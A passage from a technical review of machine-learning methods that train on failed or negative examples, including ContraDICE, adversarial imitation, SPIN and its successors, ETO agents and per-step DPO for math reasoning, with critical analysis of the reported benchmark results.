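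The main test used a simulated pole hinged to a cart. The pole starts hanging down, and the player moves the cart to swing it upright and balance it. In an earlier study, 24 participants had each made three sets of thirty 30-second attempts. For each person, Kalinowska and colleagues took three of the best attempts from the third set as positive demonstrations and three unsuccessful ones from the first set as negative demonstrations.

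They measured how long the resulting controller kept the pole upright and how far its movements were from the ideal of a permanently upright pole (the *ergodic metric*). Controllers trained on both kinds of demonstration beat those trained on positive ones alone, both on time upright (p = 4.9 × 10⁻⁷) and on the ergodic metric (p = 0.003). Controllers trained on positive demonstrations alone did not clearly beat the participants' own best attempts on time upright (p = 0.06).

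It is unclear how much of this gain came from having more data. According to the abstract, the comparison used the same number of demonstrations, but in the example shown for one participant, the positive-only controller learned from three attempts. If that was true for every participant, the combined controllers learned from twice as many.

A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Kalinowska and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to wipe a table without hitting an object on it, using either five positive demonstrations or three positive and two negative ones. Over ten runs each, the arm trained only on positive demonstrations sometimes hit the object, while the arm trained on the mixture never did and had a median score of 100% for covering the table. In this experiment, the negative demonstrations helped more than the positive ones they replaced, although ten simulated runs is very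 little evidence.

People produced all the failures in the pole experiment, mostly while trying to succeed at a task they were still learning. The result therefore supports using negative examples but doesn't show whether a model benefits from its own failures. The task also suits subtraction unusually well, because a failed attempt probably spends most of its time in states that a good controller should leave quickly.

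### A difference of divergences

Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, subtract failures in a different way, using only fixed data and no model of the physics. Their method, ContraDICE, works with the *visitation distribution* d, which gives the share of a policy's steps that fall on each combination of state and action. If d_G is the distribution for good behavior and d_B the one for bad behavior, the objective is to minimize

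KL(d ‖ d_G) − α KL(d ‖ d_B)

KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) under p. It is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they differ more. The first term therefore pulls the policy toward the good data, and the second pushes it away from the bad data with strength α.

The subtraction creates a mathematical risk. A *convex* objective is shaped like a bowl, so an optimizer that keeps going downhill can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Each divergence is convex in d, but the difference between two convex functions need not be. Expanding the logarithms shows when this one is:

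(1 − α) Σ d log d − Σ d log d_G + α Σ d log d_B

The last two sums are linear in d, so they don't affect convexity. The first sum is convex, and its multiplier is nonnegative as long as α is at most 1. The objective is therefore convex if the push away from the bad data is no stronger than the pull toward the good data.

When α is 1, the first sum disappears and the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of log(d_G/d_B) for each step. For example, if going straight in the middle of the bridge makes up 30% of the steps in both good and bad runs, its reward is log 1 = 0. If steering left near the left edge makes up 0.1% of the steps in good runs and 4% in bad runs, its reward is about −3.7.

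In practice, ContraDICE uses α below 1 and estimates the ratios between the distributions with classifiers. It then learns Q-values and clones the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(Q/β), where β is a constant. These weights are always positive, as in implicit Q-learning, so the bad runs can only make the policy copy some actions less strongly than others.

Hoang and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets covering simulated walking robots, a robot hand and a robot arm in a kitchen. For the walking robots, the learner got one expert run, ten runs marked as bad, and a large unlabeled set that mixed 30 more expert runs with weaker ones. The other datasets followed the same pattern. A score of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to the benchmark's reference expert.

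| Method | Data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Expert run | 2.9 |
| Cloning | Unlabeled runs | 26.4 |
| ReCOIL, the best rival | Expert and unlabeled runs | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE | Expert and unlabeled runs | 78.8 |
| ContraDICE | Expert, unlabeled and bad runs | 94.1 |
| DWBC-GB, an older method adapted to use bad runs | Expert, unlabeled and bad runs | 9.2 |

The two ContraDICE rows are the fairest test because they differ only in whether the bad runs were included. Adding them raised the average score by 15.3 points and improved the score on all 18 datasets, though five datasets account for about two-thirds of the gain. Most of ContraDICE's lead over cloning comes from better use of the unlabeled data. The DWBC-GB result suggests that bad runs help little when the algorithm is unsuitable, but DWBC-GB is Hoang and colleagues' own adaptation, which they describe as simple.

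The bad runs may have helped by making the expert runs easier to pick out, rather than by showing the learner which mistakes to avoid. For the walking robots, they came from the same source as the weaker runs in the unlabeled set, so they gave the classifiers ten examples of what to ignore when looking for the 30 hidden expert runs. None of the bad runs came from the learner, and many weren't really failures. Some came from a moderately skilled agent, and for some of the hand tasks they apparently came from human demonstrations.

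### Correct steps in failed runs

In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a dissertation on learning from the recorded decisions of students and clinicians, Islam (2026) criticizes earlier methods that push away from every part of a failed run equally, because they also penalize the good steps that came before the mistake.

It applies less to ContraDICE, which penalizes a step according to how much more common it is in bad runs than in good ones. But if the robot drifts to the edge, recovers skillfully and later falls for another reason, the method will treat the recovery as bad behavior unless a good run includes one like it. This could happen often with only one expert run.

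A learner can also identify which steps made a run bad by comparing whole runs. In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) use bad runs that complete the task but break safety rules. They train a network to assign a cost to each step so that a bad run's total cost exceeds that of a run from a large unlabeled set. Steps that occur equally in both runs add the same amount to each total, so only the steps that differ can make the bad run's total higher. The policy then clones the unlabeled runs while avoiding actions with a high expected future cost. Burnwal and colleagues report that it outperformed the best rival on safety by nearly 2.8 times on simulated speed-limit and navigation tasks.

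Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TW-CRL*, use timing instead. They assume that a failed run starts in a safe state and ends in a *trap state*, from which the learner can't recover, as when a robot arm pushes an object off the table. The later a state comes in the run, the more likely it is to be a trap. They therefore train a reward network to output −w(t) for the state at step t of a failed run and +w(t) for a successful one, where

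w(t) = 1 − (1 − f(t))ᵗ, with f(t) = (eᵃᵗ − 1)/(eᵃᵀ − 1)

Here T is the length of the run, and the constant a sets how sharply the label falls. With T = 20 and a = 0.2, the label is about −0.15 at step 5, −0.72 at step 10 and −1 at the end. If a good state appears late in both successful and failed runs, its positive and negative labels roughly cancel. An early mistake can still be penalized, because reinforcement learning on this reward carries the low value of a trap back to earlier actions.

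TW-CRL learns from the agent's own failures. It starts from successful demonstrations and adds the agent's attempts as training goes on, so it is not an offline method. In a maze with hidden traps and changing goals, it earned an average return of 201, compared with 114 for the best of six rivals. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object to a target, it scored −35, compared with −76 for the best rival. Some rivals treat everything the agent does as behavior to avoid, whether or not it failed. But TW-CRL also labels successful runs in a new way, so its lead over the rivals can't be attributed to the failures alone.

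Islam proposes a method, CHALIDE, for finding the point where a failed run goes wrong. It first groups stretches of behavior into strategies. It then looks for the moment when a failed run departs from the strategy it had been following, and pushes the policy away from the recorded behavior only there. Islam's dissertation outlines CHALIDE in its background chapter but reports no results for it.

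The method that Islam did test, CCHAL, gives every decision a weight instead of searching for one point of divergence. Its main application is treatment to prevent septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection. It works as follows:

1. Score each patient's record by how good the outcome was, and spread this score over the individual decisions so that similar decisions in similar situations get similar credit.
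2. For each moment in a successful record, find the 15 most similar moments among patients who avoided shock and the 15 most similar among those who went into shock. Measure how much the clinicians' actions differ between the two groups.
3. Multiply the two numbers to get a weight, and train the policy to copy the decisions in successful records with those weights.
4. Learn a reward under which successful records score higher than failed ones, and use it to improve the way the method divides records into phases of treatment.

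Step 2 deals with the objection about correct steps. Suppose the only options are to treat or to wait. If clinicians treated 12 of the 15 similar cases in both groups, the difference is 0 and the moment gets no weight, even though half the examples come from failures. If they treated 12 in the successful group and 3 in the other, the difference is about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. This calculation needs no new attempts, which matters because nobody can restart a patient's treatment from the middle to see what would have happened. (Experiments with language models can do this with a half-finished solution.)

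Islam tested CCHAL on three hospital datasets and on records of students choosing how to work with a tutoring program. The Jaccard scores below measure the overlap between the policy's choices and the recorded ones, with 1 as a perfect match. CCHAL builds on THEMES, an earlier method that doesn't contrast successes with failures.

| Dataset | THEMES | CCHAL without step 2 | CCHAL without failures in step 4 | Full CCHAL |
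|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | 0.744 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.794 |
| Christiana Care | 0.517 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.605 |
| MIMIC-III (intensive care) | 0.883 | 0.769 | 0.776 | 0.890 |
| Tutoring program | 0.617 | 0.633 | 0.623 | 0.633 |

Islam concludes from the reduced versions of CCHAL that each component is essential, since removing the failures from step 4 lowers the Mayo score by 32%. But the reduced versions also do worse than THEMES, which has neither component, on all three hospital datasets. Something other than the lost information must be hurting them, perhaps settings that suit only the full method. The full method's gain over THEMES, which ranges from 0.007 to 0.088, is a better measure of what CCHAL adds. But that gain reflects several changes at once, and no version of CCHAL leaves the failures out entirely.

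The scores also measure agreement with recorded decisions, not whether patients or students did better. In one patient's record, CCHAL recommended treatment about seven hours before the clinicians gave it. This could be a valuable early warning or a recommendation for unnecessary treatment, and it is impossible to tell which from the record.

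## Demonstrations as positives and the model's own outputs as negatives

The methods in the previous section need someone to mark runs as good or bad. Another approach counts every demonstration as good and every model output as bad, so it needs no human data beyond the demonstrations. These labels are roughly accurate while the model is much worse than the demonstrators. As the model improves, more of its outputs are correct, but training still treats them as bad. In experiments on grid-world tasks and spreadsheet formulas, removing the correct outputs from the negatives helped a lot.

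### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, borrowed an idea from image generation, where one network produces fake images while another learns to tell them from real ones. In their version, a policy produces behavior. A second network, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability D(s, a) that a given state and action came from the policy and not from the expert. Training repeats three steps:

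1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its states and actions.
2. Update the discriminator so that D rises on the policy's steps and falls on the expert's.
3. Update the policy with reinforcement learning, using log D(s, a) as the cost of each step.

Suppose the expert spends 5% of its steps near the left edge of the bridge and 95% in the middle, while the policy spends 30% near the edge and 70% in the middle. For each region, a perfect discriminator outputs the policy's share divided by the sum of the two shares, which is 0.86 near the edge and 0.42 in the middle. The corresponding costs are −0.15 and −0.86. The middle has the lower cost, so the policy shifts toward it. Once the shares match, the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere and every step has the same cost, so the costs no longer push the policy toward either region. Ho and Ermon prove that, with an ideal discriminator,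 this procedure minimizes a measure of distance between the two visitation distributions.

"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" compared its adversarial method with behavioral cloning on nine simulated control tasks. With 80 short expert recordings of a walking humanoid, cloning scored 1,397 and the adversarial method scored 10,201, slightly above the expert's 9,575. Cloning did better at moving the tip of a small robot arm to a target, scoring −11.0 with four recordings, against −32.4 for the adversarial method at its best setting.

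The method relies heavily on online interaction. The 80 humanoid recordings contain about 4,000 steps, but the policy took 75 million steps of its own during training, while behavioral cloning took none. The extra interaction alone doesn't explain the result, because two older methods that had the same amount, but could learn only simple cost functions, scored about 5,100.

### Successful runs among the negatives

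The discriminator's labels record whether the expert or the policy produced a run, not whether the run succeeded. Early in training the difference hardly matters, because the policy nearly always fails. But if the policy later succeeds 90% of the time, 90% of the negatives are successes. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, call these successes *false negatives*. To tell them from the expert's runs, the discriminator has to rely on habits of the expert that have nothing to do with the task. A successful run may then earn as little reward as a failed one.

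In principle, the expert's successes should balance the model's mislabeled successes, as in the bridge example, where D settles at ½. But when demonstrations are limited, the discriminator can memorize their quirks instead.

Żołna and colleagues used BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows instructions such as "put the green ball next to the red key", to measure the harm from treating successful runs as negatives. They used the true outcomes to remove those runs, a diagnostic they call *oracle filtering*. The policy never received these outcomes as rewards.

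They also developed a remedy that pairs a run with the wrong instruction, so it doesn't need the true outcomes. For example, a run that ends at the yellow key is almost certainly a failed attempt to "go to the red ball". The runs can come from the agent or the expert. The table gives each method's success rate with one sixty-fourth of the demonstrations that cloning needs to pass 99%.

| Method | Go to an object | Pick up an object | Put one object next to another |
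|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| Plain adversarial imitation | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| Oracle filtering | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| Agent's runs, wrong instructions | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |
| Expert's runs, wrong instructions | 99.4% | 93.1% | 96.9% |

The last two rows also use a second discriminator, which learns to tell finished expert runs from unfinished ones.

Oracle filtering is the most controlled test here because it changes only which of the agent's runs count as bad. It added 38 to 47 points to plain adversarial imitation, which did no better than behavioral cloning without it.

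The bottom row is more relevant to whose failures to use. Its negatives contain none of the agent's behavior, although the agent still practices in the environment. It scores within four points of the row above on every task and slightly higher on one. Using real failures as negatives therefore mattered a great deal in this experiment, but it made very little difference whether they came from the learner.

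### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, applied the same labeling to text. Their method, SPIN, starts from a language model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on a set of prompts and demonstrations. Each round goes as follows:

1. The current model, p_t, writes a response y′ to each prompt x.
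2. A new model, p, starts as a copy of p_t. Training raises the probability of the demonstration y relative to that of y′.
3. The new model replaces p_t, and the next round begins.

The loss in step 2 is

L = E[ ℓ( λ log( p(y|x) / p_t(y|x) ) − λ log( p(y′|x) / p_t(y′|x) ) ) ], with ℓ(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the preferred response, the model's own response as the rejected one, and last round's model as the reference. SPIN needs no separate discriminator, because the log ratio measures how much a response looks like a demonstration. It doesn't need an environment either, so each round is offline once the model has written its responses. SPIN doesn't check whether the model's response y′ is worse than the demonstration y.

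### Where SPIN stops

Chen and colleagues prove that training can't lower the loss once the model matches the demonstrators. At that point y and y′ come from the same distribution, so for any new model the two log ratios have the same average and their difference averages zero. Since ℓ is convex, the average loss is therefore at least ℓ(0) = log 2. Leaving the model unchanged achieves this minimum, because all the log ratios are then zero. Conversely, if the model doesn't match the demonstrators, some other model has a lower loss for some value of λ. The proof assumes that the network can represent the demonstrators' distribution exactly.

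They also derive what a perfectly trained round would do:

p_new(y|x) ∝ p_t(y|x) · ( p_data(y|x) / p_t(y|x) )^(1/λ)

Here p_data is the demonstrators' distribution. Suppose the demonstrators answer a certain question correctly 80% of the time and the model does so 50% of the time. With λ = 2, the model reaches 67% after one round and 74% after two, then gradually approaches 80%. But a model that starts at 90% drops to 86% after one round, because the method moves the model toward the demonstrators' distribution without measuring whether answers are correct.

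Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human demonstrations caps performance. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the field, likewise describes SPIN as a way to recover a policy that performs as well as the demonstrations.

The theory describes real training only loosely, however. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in every round but the last. By their formula, a perfectly trained round would then take the model in the example from 50% to almost 100%, and the next would take it to almost 0%. Brief training with a low learning rate presumably prevents such swings. So the proof identifies a point where training can stop, but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

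### SPIN compared with more supervised fine-tuning

The experiment used Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained by supervised fine-tuning on about 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat dataset. SPIN reused the prompts and demonstrations from 50,000 of those dialogues. The average below covers six benchmarks, including GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

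| Training | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 |
| One more epoch of supervised fine-tuning | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 |

SPIN raised the model's average benchmark score by 5 points using demonstrations the model had already seen, while further imitation training on the same dataset lowered it by almost a point. By its second round, SPIN also beat DPO trained on 62,000 new response pairs ranked by GPT-4, which had an average score of 61.31. More than three-quarters of SPIN's total gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and scores on two of the other four benchmarks fell slightly.

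OpenAI's models wrote the UltraChat dialogues used as demonstrations, although Chen and colleagues call them human demonstrations. The ceiling on Zephyr's performance was therefore the level of a much stronger model. SPIN's labels are most accurate when the model's responses are worse than the demonstrations, which was probably true of most of Zephyr's responses.

One example suggests how the negatives helped. When asked how people in Southampton commute, the starting model gave precise percentages that were probably made up, whereas the demonstration opened with a disclaimer about having no current data. Supervised fine-tuning makes the disclaimer more likely, while SPIN also makes the invented percentages less likely. After one round of SPIN, the model gave a similar disclaimer and described commuting options in general terms. But the improvement may have been partly superficial. When asked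 about the economy of another English town, the third-round model opened with the same kind of disclaimer and then quoted growth forecasts to a tenth of a percent.

### Later tests of SPIN

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, repeated the experiment with the same starting model, 50,000 UltraChat demonstrations and a different set of ten benchmarks. The results were much less favorable to SPIN.

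| Training | Demonstrations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 38.56 |
| More supervised fine-tuning | 50,000 | 40.65 |
| More supervised fine-tuning | 200,000 | 42.01 |
| SPIN, best round (third) | 50,000 | 41.14 |
| SPIN, fifth round | 50,000 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN, second round | 50,000 | 42.56 |
| T-SPIN, fifth round | 50,000 | 43.47 |

At its best, SPIN beat supervised fine-tuning on the same number of demonstrations by half a point, and that lead was gone by the fifth round. In this study, more supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset raised GSM8K from 25.85 to 42.25, while in Chen and colleagues' test it lowered the score slightly. The starting model scored only 2.76% on a test of following instructions, so some of the gains from every method may come from learning the expected format, but the claim that more supervised fine-tuning can't help still looks weak.

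Wang and colleagues give two reasons for SPIN's decline. First, the training signal fades as the model's responses approach the demonstrations. If y′ is identical to y, the log ratios cancel and the loss is log 2 regardless of the model's parameters, so nothing keeps the model from drifting. Second, SPIN compares log ratios, but the model generates text according to probabilities. In nearly half of the training examples they checked, the demonstration had the higher log ratio but the lower probability.

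Their alternative, T-SPIN, drops the reference model and compares probabilities directly. It also adds a response y₀ from the original model, and trains the new model to prefer y to y′ and, with a smaller weight, y′ to y₀. The second comparison still provides a signal when the first has faded. Without it, the fifth-round average was 41.79 instead of 43.47. T-SPIN scored almost 2 points higher than supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 demonstrations, which is better evidence than SPIN's results that a model's own outputs can add something to the demonstrations. But T-SPIN still labels the newer response as better than the original one without checking that it is.

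*Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) also reuses older outputs, training each new model against responses from up to three earlier versions.

### Correct spreadsheet formulas among the negatives

SPIN also produces false negatives whenever a task has several right answers. *FormulaSPIN* (Xie, 2026) studied models that turn a plain-language request into a spreadsheet formula. If the demonstration is SUM(A1:A5) and the model writes A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, SPIN trains against a correct answer. In another example, the demonstration may use addition and the model may use SUM, so the two updates work against each other.

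Model outputs that differ from the demonstration are often correct. In the first round, 71.4% of the model's formulas matched the demonstration exactly, 83.9% gave the right result, and 4.6% had syntax errors. So 12.5% were correct but written differently, and about 11.5% ran but gave a wrong result. Of the formulas that ran but differed from the demonstration, slightly more than half were correct.

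A program can run each formula and compare the results, which makes the problem fixable. Xie ignores formulas that fail to run, gives full weight to wrong results, and gives correct variants a weight of at most 0.25, which grows as wrong results become rarer. The light penalty is there to encourage the more concise style of the demonstrations. These are the results with Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters:

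| Training | Same formula as the demonstration | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.2% | 81.1% |
| Plain SPIN | 70.6% | 82.4% |
| Correct variants ignored | 70.1% | 86.9% |
| Correct variants penalized lightly | 74.9% | 87.1% |

Ignoring the correct variants accounts for almost all of the gain in right results over plain SPIN. The light penalty mostly made the formulas look more like the demonstrations. Xie's method also leaves out formulas that fail to run, which could account for some of the difference from plain SPIN, but few formulas failed.

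Xie reports similar gains on Qwen3-8B and several other models of about that size. Neither Xie nor Wang and colleagues tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters. A much stronger model would presumably produce more correct answers that differ from the demonstrations, which would make false negatives a bigger problem.

### Checking that the agent failed

Language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, often work in environments that return a reward at the end. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, use this reward to check the labels. Their method, Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), works like this:

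1. Train the agent on expert demonstrations by behavioral cloning.
2. Let it attempt each training task once, and record the reward.
3. Pair its attempt with the expert's demonstration of the same task. The run with the higher reward becomes the preferred one. If the rewards are equal, discard the pair.
4. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss, then go back to step 2.

A successful attempt therefore never counts as a failure just because the agent produced it. If the agent outscores the demonstration, its own attempt becomes the positive example, so the method isn't limited to the quality of the demonstrations, as SPIN is. The agent can outscore some demonstrations in the shopping task, because they came from GPT-4 and needed a reward of only 0.7 out of 1 to be included.

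Song and colleagues tested ETO with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three tasks. In WebShop, the agent buys a product that fits a description. In ScienceWorld, it carries out simple science experiments in a text-based world, and in ALFWorld it does household chores. The "new" columns below show results on unfamiliar task variations, such as boiling lead after training on boiling water. The numbers are average rewards out of 100.

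| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Cloning plus the agent's successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO, an online reinforcement learning method | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO beat cloning by 4 to 12 points. The baseline in the second row is more informative because it also uses the agent's own attempts, but only the successful ones. ETO beat this baseline by 2 to 11 points, with the largest gain on new ScienceWorld tasks. The gain there is smaller when measured by the share of tasks completed, which rose from 73.5% with cloning to 78.2% with ETO. ETO also changes the loss function, so the failures may not account for all of the improvement.

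On WebShop and ScienceWorld, performance improved for two training rounds and then declined. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and later rounds left the agent worse than cloning alone. Song and colleagues blame overfitting, since every round uses the same tasks and expert runs.

ETO also depends heavily on the cloning step. In a WebShop experiment without expert data, Song and colleagues started with an untrained model that could barely do the task. Training it on pairs of its better and worse attempts lowered its reward from 17.9 to 12.5. Training it to copy only its best attempts instead raised the reward to 48.4, and applying ETO after that raised it modestly, to 51.2.

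ETO also doesn't identify which step went wrong. Song and colleagues tried comparing single actions. They followed the expert up to some step, let the agent take over, and judged its next action by the final reward. With the usual settings, the WebShop reward fell to 8.3. With gentler training it was 62.8, slightly below cloning. The final reward depends on everything the agent does afterward, so it is a poor measure of one action.

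### A second agent that produces failures

An agent may learn little from even a genuine failure if the failure is too crude. Jung, Padhi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Co-Evolving Agents* that ETO's failures are often so far from success that the contrast mostly pushes the agent to copy the few expert runs, which leads to overfitting. In one WebShop task, the agent had to find a machine-washable curtain of a certain size for under $60. An agent trained with ETO bought an early search result without checking whether it was washable, and received a reward of 0.50. In a near miss, the agent would check the size, fabric and price but still get some detail wrong.

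To get more near misses, Jung and colleagues train a second agent, the *failure agent*, on failures alone. It starts from the same cloned model as the main agent. They then train it with DPO on pairs of failed runs, preferring the higher-reward run in each pair, so it should learn to fail less badly. The main agent trains on three kinds of pairs: expert runs against its own failures, expert runs against the failure agent's runs, and better failures against worse ones. Its loss also includes a small term for copying the preferred run. Training alternates between the two agents.

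| Model and method | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, new | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ETO | 63.0 | 65.6 | 55.5 | 49.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, with failure agent | 66.7 | 69.7 | 62.0 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, ETO | 65.7 | 58.6 | 55.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, with failure agent | 72.5 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 69.1 |

The gains over ETO are consistent, at 3 to 10 points. But when Jung and colleagues ran ETO on Llama 2, it did worse than in the original study. Song and colleagues reported 67.4, 73.8 and 65.0 on the first three tests, all higher than the results with the failure agent. The comparison within one study is fairer because the setups differ; for instance, Jung and colleagues used fewer WebShop training tasks. Still, the advantage may depend on a weak starting point.

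It is also unclear whether near misses explain the gains. Jung and colleagues count a failure as a near miss if its reward is at least about 0.6. The next table compares an ETO agent's runs with the failure agent's.

| Task | Near misses, ETO | Near misses, failure agent | Other failures, ETO | Other failures, failure agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 22.7% | 25.0% | 25.9% | 35.4% |
| ScienceWorld | 5.4% | 14.1% | 19.3% | 36.0% |
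| Database queries | 3.2% | 7.5% | 37.7% | 46.7% |

The failure agent produced more near misses on every task, but it produced even more of the cruder failures. On WebShop, near misses fell from 47% of all failures to 41%, yet the main agent improved by 3.7 points on Llama 2. A larger number of failures, or more varied ones, could explain that result just as well. Jung and colleagues did find that the failure agent's runs were more varied.

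Jung and colleagues also tested whether training any second agent would help. When they replaced the failure agent with another agent trained with ordinary ETO, the WebShop reward was 62.8, about the same as with ETO alone. The failure agent therefore contributes something beyond being a second agent, but this test changes the number, variety and quality of the failures at once. Separating these effects would require a comparison in which the main agent trains on equal numbers of near misses and crude failures.

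## Wrong solutions as training data for mathematics

Individual steps are easier to judge in mathematics than in Song and colleagues' shopping task. Researchers can cut off a solution after any step, have the model finish it several times, and count how often the final answer is correct.

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) used this method in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* to find out what wrong solutions add to correct ones. The study is old by the standards of the field, and its problems are no longer hard for leading models. Its design is still useful because it changes who wrote the correct solutions before adding the wrong ones.

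### Demonstrations from stronger models

The experiments used GSM8K and a harder set of competition problems, MATH, each with about 7,500 training examples. GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems modeled on these and solved them step by step, and their solutions served as the demonstrations. The learners were DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B. A learner's solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the stronger model's answer, which Setlur and colleagues assumed to be right.

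Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations improved slowly with more data. If D is the number of synthetic problems, the error rate on test problems fell roughly in proportion to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH. The study reports its main results as multiples of D, and these curves convert the multiples into errors:

| Synthetic problems | Error on GSM8K | Error on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 10% lower | 3% lower |
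| Eight times as many | 27% lower | 10% lower |

### The model's own correct solutions

To train on successes only, Setlur and colleagues had the fine-tuned model attempt each synthetic problem 100 times, kept up to four varied, correct solutions per problem, and trained DeepSeek-Math-7B on those. The resulting model beat supervised fine-tuning at every dataset size and did about as well as one fine-tuned on twice as many synthetic problems.

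Some of that gain could come from having four solutions per problem instead of one. But training on only one of the model's own solutions per problem still beat training on the stronger models' solutions by more than 1%, even though GPT-4 was much better at mathematics than the 7-billion-parameter learner. This is probably because the learner's own solutions are already fairly probable under the pretrained model, so it can learn from them without memorizing unfamiliar text. The twofold gain is therefore evidence for training on self-generated data, but not for training on failures, because every solution in the dataset reached the right answer.

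### Spurious steps

With the number of problems held at 8,000 or 16,000, the error rate leveled off as the number of the model's own correct solutions increased from 10,000 to 50,000, and on GSM8K it rose.

Setlur and colleagues blame *spurious steps*, which are wrong or irrelevant steps in a solution that still reaches the right answer. In one problem, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice that. One of the model's solutions correctly adds the gifts to get $45, then doubles 100 to get a "total" of $200, which it never uses, and still correctly concludes that she needs $5 more. A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts this solution, and fine-tuning on it teaches the model to repeat the pointless doubling. On another problem, the model may use the doubled number and get the wrong answer.

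To test this, they deliberately inserted spurious steps into correct solutions, choosing steps after which the model usually failed. Every solution still reached the correct answer, but the model trained on them did worse than one trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. So spurious steps can do serious harm, although the experiment doesn't show that they caused the original stall.

### Finding the step that went wrong

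The simplest way to use failures in training is DPO, with a correct solution as the preferred response and a wrong one as the rejected response. Setlur and colleagues found that this did not improve on supervised fine-tuning, even after they tuned β. Pairing solutions whose wording differed as much as possible worked somewhat better.

What did work was *per-step DPO*, a method they took from *Self-Explore* (2024). It goes as follows:

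1. Sample wrong solutions from the fine-tuned model (eight per problem in this study).
2. Cut each one off after its first step, sample several continuations, and use them to estimate the chance of success from there. Do the same after every later step.
3. Find the first step with the lowest estimate, called the *first pit*.
4. Use the solution up to and including that step as the negative, and throw the rest away.
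5. Train with DPO, using a correct solution as the preferred response.

Suppose a model is given this problem: a baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls, burns 6, sells half of the rest for $2 each and spends $10 on flour. How much money is left? The answer is $32, but the model makes a mistake in its third step.

| Step | What the model writes | Chance of success afterward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 12 = 48 rolls | 0.8 | – |
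| 2 | 48 − 6 = 42 rolls left | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| 3 | Half of 42 is 24 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 24 × 2 = 48 dollars | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 48 − 10 = 38 dollars | 0 | 0 |

Step 3 is the first to reach the lowest estimate, 0, so the negative example consists of steps 1 to 3. The method rightly leaves out steps 4 and 5, which are valid arithmetic on a wrong number. The last column shows the advantage of each step. Step 2 is correct, so the small drop in the estimate there is probably noise. For example, 8 of 10 continuations might succeed from one point and 7 of 10 from the next.

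The negative example still contains two correct steps. *Self-Explore* avoids penalizing them by adding steps 1 and 2 to the prompt, after the problem. The preferred response is a continuation from there that reached $32, and the rejected response is step 3 alone. Setlur and colleagues report generating their training data this way, but their written algorithm rejects steps 1 to 3 in favor of a complete correct solution, which would penalize the correct steps too.

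The rule can also pick the wrong step. If one in ten continuations had recovered from the mistake in step 3, the estimates might be 0.8, 0.7, 0.1, 0, 0. The first pit would then be step 4, which contains no new error. Choosing the step with the largest drop would still identify step 3.

### The eightfold result

Per-step DPO was about as good as supervised fine-tuning on eight times as many synthetic problems. It also beat success-only training at every dataset size. Based on the curves above, using eight times the data lowers the error rate by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH, which is a solid improvement but smaller than "eight times" makes it sound.

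Ordinary DPO also used the model's wrong solutions and gained nothing, so most of the benefit must come from knowing where each solution went wrong. That knowledge came from extra continuations, which the verifier had to check. A tighter test of whether the failures themselves help would use the same number of continuations on correct solutions alone, for instance to delete spurious steps before fine-tuning.

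A related experiment suggests that this might work fairly well. Setlur and colleagues searched correct solutions in the same way for steps with a low chance of success, and added those steps as further negatives. This lowered the error on MATH at every dataset size, so useful negatives can also come from correct solutions.

### The link to advantage-weighted reinforcement learning

Setlur and colleagues prove that an idealized version of per-step DPO ends at the same policy as a known form of reinforcement learning, which maximizes

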